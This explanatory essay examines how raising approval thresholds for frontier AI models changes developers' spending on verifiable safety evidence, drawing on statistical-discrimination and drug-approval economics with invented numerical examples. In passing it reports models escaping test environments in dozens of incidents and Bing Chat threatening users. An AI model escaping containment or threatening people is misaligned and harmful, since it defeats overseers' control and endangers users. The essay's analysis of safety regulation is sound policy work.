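# How stricter approval thresholds affect AI developers' investment in verifiable safety evidence

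## What is being asked, and what counts as evidence

Drug makers must show a public authority that a product is safe and effective before they can sell it. In 2026, American officials and legislators moved towards similar rules for frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Every such rule includes an approval threshold, which is the strength of evidence a regulator requires before it lets a developer train or release a system. The question is whether developers invest more or less in safety evidence when a regulator raises that threshold.

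On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them out of public use. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in all but name. The administration kept its framework secret, and members of Congress wrote to ask which "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" the Commerce Department had applied, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo.

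Suppose the threshold is public and the regulator raises it. Last year it accepted the developer's own test results, but now it requires an outside team to repeat the tests. It also requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer can pay for both, submit weaker evidence and risk rejection, keep the model for internal use, or drop the project. Economists call the decision whether to apply "participation" and treat it separately from how much evidence an applicant gathers.

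Advocates usually take the direction of the effect for granted, though it could differ between thresholds. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026), senators wrote that clear standards would preserve "incentives to build and use trusted American models". People who would rather regulate the uses of AI have the opposite worry, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). They fear that licensing and numerous, overlapping technical standards take away developers' freedom to experiment.

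### Approval thresholds, coverage thresholds and safety floors

The word "threshold" has at least two meanings in AI policy. The MONITOR Act, a Senate bill of December 2026, contains an approval threshold, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). A coverage threshold is the size, compute or revenue above which a rule applies to a developer. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, sets one at 10²⁶ training operations (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Raising an approval threshold makes a regime stricter, while raising a coverage threshold makes it looser, because some developers are no longer covered and the rest don't have to prove anything more. A single bill can contain both. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal proposal, the rule covers developers at 10²⁶ operations and requires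 them to submit to government testing before deployment (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

A safety floor is a minimum level of actual safety. Some economic models assume that the regulator observes safety directly and forbids anything below the floor. The closest example in AI legislation is the draft SAFE AI Act, which, Hashim and colleagues report, would require models to meet safety standards set by the government. But government evaluators would check those standards by testing, and test results are evidence of safety that can mislead. A floor that has to be verified with imperfect tests works much like an approval threshold.

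### What a developer can buy

A developer that faces a stricter approval threshold can spend on a safer system, on more informative tests of the system it already has, or on a better-looking report. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. These are separate investments because better safeguards change the system, while better tests leave it unchanged but make a dangerous system more likely to fail, for instance because outside evaluators get deeper access or more time.

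A developer can make its safety report look better without making its model safer, by choosing flattering benchmarks, rerunning a test until the model passes, or leaving out bad episodes. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on the causes. They also cite a systematic study by Ren and colleagues, who found that many benchmarks meant to measure harmlessness mostly reflected a model's general capability. A developer can raise its "safety" score on such a benchmark just by building a more capable model. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) also describes "information capture", in which regulated companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit.

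Verifiable safety evidence means test results, audits, documentation or arguments that an outsider can check. Money spent on polishing the presentation may appear under the same budget heading, so a rise in safety spending does not by itself show what the developer paid for.

### The two errors and Bayes' rule

A regulator can go wrong by approving an unsafe system or by rejecting a safe one. With a given test, a stricter pass mark reduces wrongful approvals but adds wrongful rejections. How sure the regulator should be before approving a system depends on how bad each error is. If approving an unsafe system does nine times as much harm as rejecting a safe one, the regulator should approve only when it is at least 90% confident that the system is safe. At 90%, a one-in-ten chance of the larger harm balances a nine-in-ten chance of the smaller.

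Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a test result justifies. Take 100 developers, and assume for simplicity that those who have invested in safety have safe systems and the others do not. The regulator thinks that 80 have invested. This is its prior belief, the estimate it holds before seeing any developer's evidence. Systems from developers that invested pass the test 90% of the time, and systems from those that did not pass it 30% of the time. Then 72 developers with safe systems pass and so do 6 with unsafe ones, and the chance that a developer which passed has invested is

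72 / (72 + 6) = 92%.

That clears the 90% threshold, though the regulator still approves 6 unsafe systems and rejects 8 safe ones. If the regulator had thought that only 50 of the 100 had invested, the same pass would have made it only 45 / (45 + 15) = 75% confident that the system was safe, and it would have refused approval.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result counts as evidence. It is the probability of the result from a developer that has not invested, divided by the probability from one that has, which here is 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. (Many textbooks invert it.) For a pass, a smaller ratio is stronger evidence of investment. The regulator divides its prior odds by the ratio to get its new odds, so odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1. A 90% bar requires odds of 9 to 1. To reach it, a developer the regulator already trusts at 80% needs a ratio no higher than 4/9, while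 the limit is 1/9 for one trusted at 50% and 1/36 for one trusted at 20%. A regulator that applies the same bar to every developer therefore requires much stronger evidence from those it trusts least.

The same arithmetic shows that a developer's spending can have opposite effects. In the table, a more informative test catches more unsafe systems, while a polished report gets more of them approved.

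| Evidence behind the pass | Pass rate if invested / if not | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass, prior belief 20% | Prior belief 50% | Prior belief 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 90% / 30% | 1/3 | 43% | 75% | 92% |
| More informative test | 90% / 10% | 1/9 | 69% | 90% | 97% |
| Ordinary test, polished report | 90% / 60% | 2/3 | 27% | 60% | 86% |

The better test raises a developer with a 50% prior to the approval threshold, even though its system has not changed. Polishing results has the opposite effect, even for honest developers. Once the regulator knows that weak applicants can make their results look better than they are, a pass is no longer enough to approve a developer from a group with an 80% prior.

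Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a developer and the regulator approves everyone who passes. If investing in safety raises the chance of passing from 30% to 90%, it is worth $60 million. The developer's best response (the choice that serves it best, given what the other side does) is then to invest if safety costs less than $60 million. Under the polished report, the gap between the two pass rates falls to 30 points, so real safety work is worth only $30 million. A stricter pass mark also changes the gap. The usual theoretical result is that investment first rises as the pass mark gets stricter, then falls.

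In an equilibrium, each side is making its best response to the other, and the regulator's belief about developers is correct. If 80 of the 100 developers can invest for less than $60 million, those 80 do so, the prior belief of 80% is correct, and the regulator has no reason to stop approving those who pass. This equilibrium may not be the only one, because a regulator that expects little investment and refuses everyone gives developers no reason to invest.

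### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing or inconclusive. Under an approval rule, the developer loses, because it may not release a model without proof of safety. Under ordinary rules, a company may sell its product until an authority or an injured party makes a case against it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays a Politico report on a draft bill that follows the ordinary approach. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for the order.

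Some arrangements fall in between. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler that would give the National Security Agency 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to review a model before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway, so a slow review could hold up a release for at most 60 days.

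The value of safety evidence to a developer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under an approval rule, a developer that knows too little about its model cannot release it. If the state must prove danger instead, the developer loses little by not knowing, and an alarming test result strengthens the state's case. This weak incentive to test may be why Anthropic's draft also requires developers to test their models and have them independently evaluated.

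The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" is about a different burden of proof, namely how much proof of danger legislators need before they impose any rule. Casper and colleagues collect the calls for a high standard. Gavin Newsom, vetoing California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing regulation unchanged until people understand how much risk AI adds over earlier computer systems. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has past data to calibrate a probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took the more qualified position that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

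Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is a biased sample, because companies disclose selectively, researchers study what is easy to measure, and an unprecedented failure leaves no record before it happens. They point to the nine successful launches that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rules also affect how much evidence exists. Without a duty to document dangers, companies have a reason not to write them down, and the paper quotes legal guidance warning that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later implicate the company in court. Casper and colleagues therefore distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it, through registration, risk assessments or incident reports. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay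 substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules. To the complaint that process rules are burdensome, they answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome of them.

The two camps agree on a good deal. Bommasani and his co-authors also wanted a registry, evaluations and incident reporting, but they gave regulators no particular role in them, so much of the remaining dispute is over whether these measures should be mandatory. Some who want evidence also accept more than observed harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well. Newsom's position has since shifted. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments, he unveiled recommendations for state-set baseline standards and independent testing, according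 to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Casper and colleagues' claim that the supply of evidence depends on the rules is useful for the question about thresholds, but they support it with history and legal reasoning and do not measure it. The claim also covers less than it may seem to, because a rule that blocks release until a developer has proved safety is substantive by their definition, and a duty to hand over documents can produce evidence from a company that would never have tried to meet a strict approval threshold.

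### What theory, experiments and field studies can establish

Economic theory works out what follows from stated assumptions. Economists who assume that developers maximise profit, the regulator applies Bayes' rule and the pass rates are known can prove that investment must rise or fall once the approval threshold passes a certain level, and can identify which assumption is responsible. Theory cannot show whether a real regulator's threshold is above or below that level, and the $60 million figure above was calculated from invented numbers.

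Laboratory experiments can test the models' assumptions about how people behave. Researchers can pay volunteers to play applicants and evaluators, fix the costs and pass rates, and assign the approval standard at random. Any difference in investment between groups then comes from the standard or from chance, and researchers can estimate how much chance could explain. But they cannot reproduce the situation of a company with lawyers, investors and a rival about to launch.

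Studies of drugs, devices, schools and licensed occupations measure the size of effects where the stakes are real. They have difficulty showing that a stricter standard caused a change in behaviour, because regulators often tighten standards after a scandal, and a scandal changes behaviour by itself. Average spending per firm can also mislead when some firms leave the market. For example, ten firms might each spend $10 million on evidence until a higher bar drives out four and leads the other six to spend $15 million each. Average spending then rises by half, but total spending falls from $100 million to $90 million. Applying any such figure to AI also assumes that tests of AI systems separate safe from unsafe about as well as the other industry's tests do.

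Studying AI developers directly avoids that assumption, but there are very few cases. The Center for American Progress counts three American companies with a clear lead, and they watch one another. Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited its own launch. The restriction had therefore probably affected OpenAI too, which is the obvious company to compare with Anthropic.

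## Theory I: when a regulator's low expectations confirm themselves

A regulator that expects developers to neglect safety can bring the neglect about by setting its approval threshold too high. Economists first studied self-fulfilling expectations like this in the labour market, where employers decide whom to promote on imperfect information. Much later work builds on the model in Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*

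### Phelps and Arrow

The model belongs to the literature on statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by beliefs about their group. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, trace this literature to Edmund Phelps (1972) and Kenneth Arrow (1973), who explained such discrimination in different ways.

Phelps took differences between groups as given. In his model, an employer sees a test score equal to the worker's true skill plus random error, and estimates the skill as a weighted average of the score and the group's average. The weight on the score is σ² / (σ² + σε²), where σ² is the variance of skill within the group and σε² is the variance of the error. If the two variances are equal, the score and the group's average count equally. The employer then rates a worker who scores 80 at 70 if the group's average is 60,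 but at 60 if the average is 40. The noisier the test, the more weight the employer gives to the group's average. In 1983, Lundberg and Startz extended the model by letting workers decide how much to train. They found, as Fang and Moro report, that workers train less when the test is noisier, because an employer who gives less weight to the score also gives less credit for the training that raised it.

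Arrow showed that groups could end up different even if they started out the same. In his model, a firm pays a fixed cost to find out whether a worker is skilled, and competition drives its profit to zero. Suppose a skilled worker produces 100 and each check costs 20. If 80% of a group is skilled, the firm spends 25 on checks for every skilled worker it finds, so it can pay a wage of 75. If only 40% is skilled, it spends 50 on checks per skilled worker and can pay a wage of 50. The lower wage gives members of that group less reason to acquire the skill, so the skilled share can stay at 40%. Fang and Moro point out a flaw in this model. An unskilled worker who takes the skilled job ends up with no wage, so no unskilled worker should take it, and then the firm would have nobody to screen out.

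### Coate and Loury's model

Coate and Loury kept Arrow's idea but held wages fixed. Their model has many identical employers, each randomly matched with many workers. An employer gives each worker either an ordinary job or a demanding one. The demanding job is worth w more to every worker, but the employer loses money if it gives that job to someone unqualified. Workers become qualified only by investing beforehand, for example by working hard at school, which is harder for some than for others.

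The employer can't see who has invested. It sees each worker's group and score on a noisy test. Scores range from 0 to 1, and workers who have invested are more likely to score high. The employer picks a standard, s, for each group and gives the demanding job to everyone in the group who scores at least s. The smaller the share of a group it believes has invested, the higher the standard it sets, for the same reason that a regulator with a fixed 90% bar needs stronger evidence from developers it trusts less.

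In the AI version, developers correspond to the workers, a regulator to the employers, approval to the demanding job, and the approval threshold to the standard. The investment is safety work that the regulator cannot observe directly. The test is free and its quality is fixed, so the model covers spending on safety itself but not on better tests or a more flattering report.

### Why investment rises and then falls

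Let Fq(s) be the probability that a developer which has invested scores below the threshold, and Fu(s) the same probability for a developer which has not. (The letters stand for "qualified" and "unqualified".) The first developer wins approval with probability 1 − Fq(s), the second with probability 1 − Fu(s). Investing is therefore worth the value of approval times the difference between the two:

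w × [Fu(s) − Fq(s)]

A developer invests if the cost is less than the gain from investing. At a threshold of 0 every developer passes and at a threshold of 1 none does, so in both cases a developer gains nothing by investing.

Raising the threshold very slightly affects only developers whose results fall right at it. While the likelihood ratio of those results is above one, the increase does more harm to developers that have not invested than to those that have, so the gain from investing grows. Once the ratio drops below one, a further increase does more harm to developers that have invested, and the gain shrinks. The gain therefore peaks where the ratio passes one. Coate and Loury assume that the ratio never rises as results improve, meaning that a better result is never worse evidence of investment. If the ratio falls steadily, it passes one only once, so there is a single peak.

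An invented example, not Coate and Loury's, illustrates the sizes involved. Suppose test results t have density 2t for developers that have invested and 2(1 − t) for those that have not. Then Fq(s) = s² and Fu(s) = 2s − s², so Fu(s) − Fq(s) = 2s(1 − s). Suppose also that developers' costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, and that approval is worth 1.6 times that maximum. The share of developers that invest is then 3.2s(1 − s).

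| Threshold s | Pass rate if invested / if not | Share investing | Right / wrong approvals per 100 developers | Share of approved developers that invested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% / 64% | 51% | 49 / 31 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 75% / 25% | 80% | 60 / 5 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 36% / 4% | 51% | 18 / 2 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 19% / 1% | 29% | 5.5 / 0.7 | 88% |

Investment peaks at a threshold of 0.5, where the likelihood ratio, (1 − s)/s, equals one. The same share of developers invests at 0.2 as at 0.8. At 0.2 many hold back because they will probably pass without investing, and at 0.8 because they will probably fail even if they invest. Raising the threshold therefore increases investment up to 0.5 and reduces it beyond that.

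Unsafe releases can fall even when investment falls. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts wrong approvals from 5 per 100 developers to fewer than 1, mainly because the regulator approves hardly anyone. But approved systems are slightly less likely to be safe (88%, down from 92%). Although the stricter test is better at catching developers that have not invested, there are so many more of them that they make up a larger share of approvals.

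### How the trap works

So far the threshold has been fixed. In Coate and Loury's model the employer chooses it after forming a belief about how many workers have invested. Suppose a regulator does the same, and that a wrong approval costs it four times what a right one gains. It then wants to be 80% confident before approving. If it believes that a share π of developers has invested, Bayes' rule gives the threshold at which a result is just good enough:

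s = 4(1 − π) / (4 − 3π)

A regulator that believes 80% of developers have invested sets the approval threshold at 0.5. At that threshold 80% do invest, so the belief is correct. A regulator that believes no developer has invested sets the threshold at 1 and approves nobody. No developer then invests, so this belief is correct too.

A belief of 44% also confirms itself, with a threshold of about 0.83, but it is a tipping point. Coate and Loury test for this by assuming that the regulator's belief in each round equals the share of developers that invested in the round before. If the belief starts at 40%, the regulator sets the threshold at 0.857, and 39.2% invest. The regulator then lowers its belief to 39.2% and raises the threshold to 0.861, and 38.2% invest, followed by 37.1% and 35.9% in the next two rounds. The share falls slowly at first, but by the seventeenth round it is below 10%,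 and it keeps falling towards zero.

A regulator that instead starts by expecting 50% of developers to invest sets the threshold at 0.8, and 51.2% invest. It then lowers the threshold to 0.792, and 52.7% invest. The share passes 60% in the sixth round and reaches 79.9% in the eleventh. The developers, the test and the losses from mistakes are the same in both cases, and the two regulators' starting expectations differ by only ten percentage points.

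Coate and Loury prove that more than one outcome is possible under fairly general conditions. Their proof compares two curves. The first shows the share of workers who would invest at each standard, which rises and then falls as the standard gets stricter. The second shows the belief about that share that would lead an employer to choose each standard, and it slopes downwards because more pessimistic employers set higher standards. The second curve is higher near both ends, so if the first rises above it anywhere in between, the curves must cross at least twice. In the invented example, the first curve is higher at a threshold of 0.7, where 67% of developers would invest but a regulator would choose that threshold if it believed only 63% had.

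In the labour market, two groups of equally able workers can settle at different crossings. Employers' belief about the group that invests less is then accurate, but they are wrong if they attribute the difference to ability. Employers and workers would both be better off at the crossing with more investment. The proof shows that such a trap can exist, but not how common it is. Economists have since investigated that question in laboratory experiments and among managers in French supermarkets.

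A regulator that becomes more cautious can also fall into the trap. In the invented example, if the regulator requires only 75% confidence, 79% of developers invest, and even a regulator that starts out very pessimistic gradually reaches that outcome. At 80%, the outcome depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. High investment remains possible until the required confidence reaches 83.3%, when 75% of developers still invest. Above that threshold, no level of investment above zero can last. A small increase in caution can therefore reduce investment from three-quarters of developers to none, and data collected just before the increase would give little warning.

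### When an easier standard weakens investment

Coate and Loury asked whether affirmative action could break the trap, modelling it as a rule that employers must give the demanding job to both groups at the same rate. The rule works if a higher standard always leads to fewer promotions once workers have adjusted their investment. Equal promotion rates then require equal standards, and equal standards produce equal investment. Without that condition, employers may comply by setting a lower standard for the group they believe is less qualified.

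Their illustration uses a test with three results: pass, unclear and fail. In one set of numbers that fits it, workers who invest get an unclear result 30% of the time and otherwise pass, while workers who don't invest get an unclear result 20% of the time and otherwise fail. The demanding job is worth 0.7 times the highest cost of investing, and employers want to be 60% confident that a worker has invested.

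If an employer rejects workers with unclear results, investing raises a worker's chance of promotion by 70 percentage points, and 49% of workers invest. The employer can then be only 59% confident that a worker with an unclear result has invested, which is just too low to justify promotion. If the employer accepts unclear results, investing raises the chance of promotion by 80 points, 56% of workers invest, and the employer's confidence is 66%, which is high enough. Each policy therefore leads to the level of investment that justifies it. Suppose employers are strict with a minority group and lenient with the majority, and the government then requires equal promotion rates.

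If the minority is fewer than one worker in twelve, the cheapest way for employers to comply is to promote about 21% of the minority workers who fail. A minority worker who doesn't invest now has a 37% chance of the job, compared with none before, and the share who invest falls from 49% to 44%. Employers promote both groups at the same rate, but their opinion of the minority has worsened and is still accurate. Coate and Loury call this a "patronizing equilibrium".

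A regulator could produce something similar without a quota. Suppose it could refuse approval but ran out of time on a fifth of its reviews, and those models went ahead by default, as they would under the Gottheimer–Lawler bill. At a threshold of 0.5 in the invented example, a developer would gain a fifth less from investing, and the share of developers that invest would drop from 80% to 64%.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, *Complementary Bias* (Craig and Fryer, 2017) cites a finding by Altonji and Blank that patronizing equilibria disappear when workers choose how much to invest, not just whether to invest. Safety work is mostly a question of how much. Second, the investment may pay off even after approval. In *Statistical Discrimination, Affirmative Action, and Mismatch* (Ryoo, 1995), a worker's effort also raises later output, and raises it more in the demanding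 job. A lower standard then increases investment, because workers are more likely to reach the job where their effort is worth most. If safety work wins a developer customers or prevents expensive accidents after release, easing a lax threshold further may do less damage than the hump implies, while tightening a strict one could still discourage safety work.

Coate and Loury also compared two kinds of subsidy. A large payment to employers for each promotion can backfire, because it leads them to lower the standard too far. A payment to workers who get the job increases their investment at any standard they have some chance of meeting. For AI, the equivalent choice is between pressing the regulator to approve more systems and making approval more valuable, for instance by giving approved developers access to government contracts. In the invented example, the no-investment outcome stops being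 stable if the value of approval rises from 1.6 times the highest cost of investing to more than twice that cost. If the regulator wanted 99% confidence, approval would have to be worth about fifty times the highest cost to make that outcome unstable. Making approval more valuable doesn't help if the regulator is refusing everyone.

### From many employers to one regulator

In Coate and Loury's model, an employer acting alone cannot stop low expectations from confirming themselves. Workers decide whether to invest before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's more generous standard hardly changes their decision. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in. In a footnote, they consider an employer that deals with its own workers over time. They write that if this employer understood the situation, it would experiment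 with different standards to find out whether its beliefs were valid. A national AI regulator is much more like that employer, because developers know whose threshold they have to meet and a change in it affects all of them.

The number of developers also matters. In the original model, people don't take into account that their own investment improves employers' opinion of the whole group, so they invest too little. A regulator that oversees a handful of frontier developers can keep a separate record for each, so a developer that invests this year gets some of the benefit itself, as an easier threshold next year. This weakens the trap but does not remove it, because a developer has no reason to start building a record if the regulator expects nothing of it and refuses it whatever the results.

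A distrusted developer that wins approval may even have an advantage over other approved developers when it submits its next model. Fang and Moro describe a model by Fryer in which employers hold one group to a harsher standard when hiring. The members of that group who are hired may therefore be more talented than their colleagues and more likely to be promoted later.

The trap also depends on nobody investing for other reasons. Suppose 5% of developers in the invented example would do the safety work whatever the regulator did, because of their founders' convictions or their fear of lawsuits. The regulator would then be wrong to believe that nobody invests, and the threshold it sets would leave enough reward for a few more developers to invest. The share that invests rises round by round to about 81%. With five frontier developers, one such developer would be 20% of the total, so the complete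 collapse in the model is unlikely in frontier AI. A partial version is more plausible, in which a regulator demands more of one developer or type of developer than it would if that developer expected to be believed.

Competition also makes the model harder to apply to AI developers. Coate and Loury fix the value of the demanding job, and the two groups in their model do not affect each other. Fang and Moro describe a model by Moro and Norman in which wages adjust, and when one group invests more, the other has less incentive to invest. AI developers sell to the same customers, so approval is probably worth less to each when its rivals also have it. More safety work by one developer could then reduce another's incentive to do it.

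### Committing to a threshold in advance

A single regulator can escape the trap by fixing its threshold before developers decide whether to invest, and keeping that threshold regardless of what it later believes. In the invented example, a regulator that commits to 0.5 gets 80% of developers to invest, even if it began by expecting none to. That share is 3.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, which depends on the threshold, not on the regulator's belief. Once the regulator knows that 80% have invested, it has no reason to regret the commitment, because 0.5 is also the threshold it would then choose.

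The promise works only if developers believe it. If they expect the regulator to tighten to 0.9, only 29% invest. If the regulator keeps its promise anyway, it approves about 22 safe systems and 18 unsafe ones per 100 developers. It bears that loss until developers start to believe it, and it may not be willing or entitled to wait if an unsafe system could do catastrophic harm. The promise must also be public, because developers can respond only to the threshold they expect. The Commerce Department's secret framework therefore could not have worked as a commitment of this kind.

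A stricter regulator gains more from committing to a threshold but finds the commitment harder to keep. Suppose the regulator in the example wants 90% confidence instead of 80%. If it sets the threshold according to its beliefs, the only possible outcome is that no developer invests. If it commits to a threshold of 0.55, 79% of developers invest. It then correctly approves 55 of every 100 developers and wrongly approves 4, so on average it can be 93% confident in the systems it approves.

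But when a developer scores exactly 0.55, the regulator is only 82% confident. The safety work is already paid for by then, so the regulator would prefer to raise the threshold to about 0.70 and reject such developers. Developers who expect this invest less, which would justify a still higher threshold, until nobody invests. To keep the good outcome, the regulator has to approve some systems that it would reject if it looked at each one separately. A statute or a published rule that is slow to change could hold the regulator to the original threshold, as could a court that overturns refusals of developers who met it. But these protections would also make it harder to respond to a newly discovered danger.

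Committing to a threshold does not help the regulator choose the right one. A regulator that commits to 0.9 gets 29% investment as long as it keeps that commitment. To find the threshold that maximizes investment, it needs to know how often developers that have invested, and developers that have not, would reach each test result. It could learn these rates by experimenting with different thresholds, as Coate and Loury's lone employer would, but with only a few developers each round would provide little information, and a threshold set too low could let a dangerous system through.

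### Bonds

A regulator can also ask developers to post a bond. Ryoo says that the low-investment outcomes in models like Coate and Loury's can disappear when workers post a bond and forfeit it if they turn out to be unqualified. He makes this claim while discussing earlier work and does not prove it.

Suppose approval is worth $100 million to a developer, and a developer that neglected safety is certain to be found out later. If the regulator requires a bond of slightly more than $100 million, which a developer forfeits if it is found to have neglected safety, a developer that has not invested in safety would lose money by winning approval, so it does not apply. Only developers that have invested apply, and a regulator that understands this can approve them with little testing. This is called screening, because the terms of the offer lead good and bad applicants to choose differently. The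 regulator no longer needs a favourable prior belief, because the decision to apply is evidence that the developer has invested.

The required bond grows quickly if neglect is hard to detect. With a one-in-ten chance of being found out, the bond has to exceed $1 billion to have the same effect. Smaller developers might be unable to raise that much, however careful they are. The regulator also has to distinguish neglect from bad luck, or careful developers will stay away too. A bond works best if developers know whether they have done enough. Workers in Ryoo's model are unsure of their ability, and he notes that this rules out a better contract. A developer that cannot tell whether its safety work has succeeded is in much the same position.

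### When developers doubt the regulator too

Craig and Fryer model mistrust on both sides. Employers also make an investment that workers cannot observe, such as offering flexible hours or creating a workplace where minority workers can do well. Workers get a noisy signal of whether an employer has invested, then decide whether to apply. They would rather have no job than work for an employer that has not invested. For an AI regulator, the equivalent investment would be hiring competent evaluators and building secure facilities. A developer that doubts the regulator has done this may expect long delays or leaks of its trade secrets, and decide not to seek approval.

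The worker's gain from investing is now [Fu(s) − Fq(s)] multiplied by the value of applying, which depends on how many employers the worker believes have invested. If workers are pessimistic enough, they do not apply, and skills are worth nothing to them at any standard. Employers that receive no applications have no reason to invest either. Craig and Fryer show that their model always has an outcome in which neither side invests. Under the conditions they study, this outcome is also stable, so a slight improvement in trust fades.

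Their numerical example has two stable outcomes, one where everyone on both sides invests and one where nobody does. The tipping point between them is one-third of each side investing. If 40% of each side invests at first, the share rises to 45% in the next round, then to 54% and 69%, and eventually to 100%. If it starts at 30%, it falls to 27.5%, then to 23%, and eventually to zero.

In this setting, a developer that does not trust the regulator to run a competent review gains nothing from a reasonable pass mark, so a promise about the threshold is not enough. Craig and Fryer prove that no policy can reliably reach the good outcome by changing only one of the four decisions involved (whether each side invests, whether workers apply, and what standard employers set). Changing certain pairs is enough, including the employers' standard and the employers' investment. This is encouraging for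 regulation because one regulator controls both corresponding decisions. It can publish a threshold it will keep to and visibly pay for the staff and equipment to apply it. The regulator will have less reason to make this investment for unusual systems. Craig and Fryer find that employers with fixed costs invest less on behalf of small groups, and expertise in a type of model that only one developer builds would be a similar case.

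Their preferred policy is "investment insurance". The government judges for itself whether workers have invested, and offers to hire those it considers qualified if employers turn them away. It makes a matching promise to employers that invest. In the model, no other policy does better. Insuring workers costs nothing if the government sees the same test results as employers and applies the standard that the favoured group already faces, because employers then turn away nobody who meets it. An AI version might repay the safety costs of a developer that meets the published threshold and is refused anyway. The regulator would pay only if it broke its word, so it would have a financial reason not to tighten the threshold after the fact.

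The evidence that two-sided policies work better comes from job training. Craig and Fryer cite randomised evaluations of Year Up and Per Scholas, American programmes that involve employers closely in the training. Participants earned on average 30% more than the comparison groups, while the average effect on monthly earnings across 207 other programmes was 9.3%. Craig and Fryer call this evidence preliminary and acknowledge that programmes like Year Up differ from ordinary training in many other ways that could explain the gap.

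## Theory II: when the applicant pays for the tests

In Coate and Loury's model, the test is free and every applicant takes it once. A developer seeking approval for an AI system usually pays for its own tests, and it decides how many to run and when to give up. Economists and statisticians have modelled this situation, mostly for drug approval. In their models, a higher approval threshold leads applicants that stay in the process to buy more evidence, but it leads others to quit sooner or never apply.

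### Testing until someone stops

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model an applicant that pays for research as it proceeds. The product is either good or bad, and at the start neither the applicant nor the evaluator knows which. They begin with the same estimate of the chance that it is good and both see every result, so they always agree on it. The applicant profits from approval whether the product is good or bad, while the evaluator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one.

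Testing ends when confidence in the product either reaches the approval threshold or falls so low that the remaining chance of approval is no longer worth the cost of more tests. The applicant chooses this lower quitting point, and Henry and Ottaviani prove that it rises when the approval threshold does. A higher threshold takes longer and costs more to reach, so it takes less bad news to make the applicant abandon the product.

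If testing were free and delay did no harm, a high threshold would have no drawback. Suppose 50 out of 100 developers have safe systems. With a threshold of 90% confidence, all 50 safe systems would eventually win approval, along with 5 or 6 unsafe ones. At 99%, all 50 would still win approval, usually with no unsafe ones.

The next table adds the cost of testing. The example is invented and uses a version of Henry and Ottaviani's model that ignores delay. Approval is worth $100 million, every developer starts at 50% confidence, and tests are expensive enough that a developer facing a 90% threshold gives up if its confidence falls to 20%.

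| Approval threshold | Developer gives up at | Safe / unsafe systems approved per 100 developers | Average spending on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 43 / 10.8 | $18 million |
| 90% | 20% | 39 / 4.3 | $22 million |
| 95% | 25% | 34 / 1.8 | $24 million |
| 99% | 39% | 18 / 0.2 | $16 million |

As the threshold rises, spending on evidence rises and then falls, as investment in safety did in Coate and Loury's model, though for a different reason. At 99%, a developer quits once its confidence falls from 50% to 39%, which can happen after a few unlucky results. Of the 50 safe systems, 32 never reach the market. A developer that started with 30% confidence would run no tests at this threshold, but some at 95%.

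Raising the approval threshold from 95% to 99% prevents 1.6 unsafe approvals per 100 developers, but also prevents 16 safe ones. Ignoring the cost of tests, the change is worth making only if a wrongful approval does at least ten times as much harm as a wrongful rejection.

### Who can commit to what

Henry and Ottaviani compare three arrangements, which they match to periods in American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association screened drugs on whatever evidence the makers submitted, and it couldn't ask for more. Under this arrangement, a drug maker stops testing as soon as the evaluator would rather approve than reject. This arrangement has the lowest threshold of the three and the most persistent applicants.

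A 1938 law began giving the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to ask for further evidence. A regulator with that power demands more evidence than it needs, because the applicant pays for the tests. When the evidence is only just enough for approval, the regulator expects no gain from approving, so it loses nothing by waiting for another result. Applicants foresee these extra demands and give up earlier.

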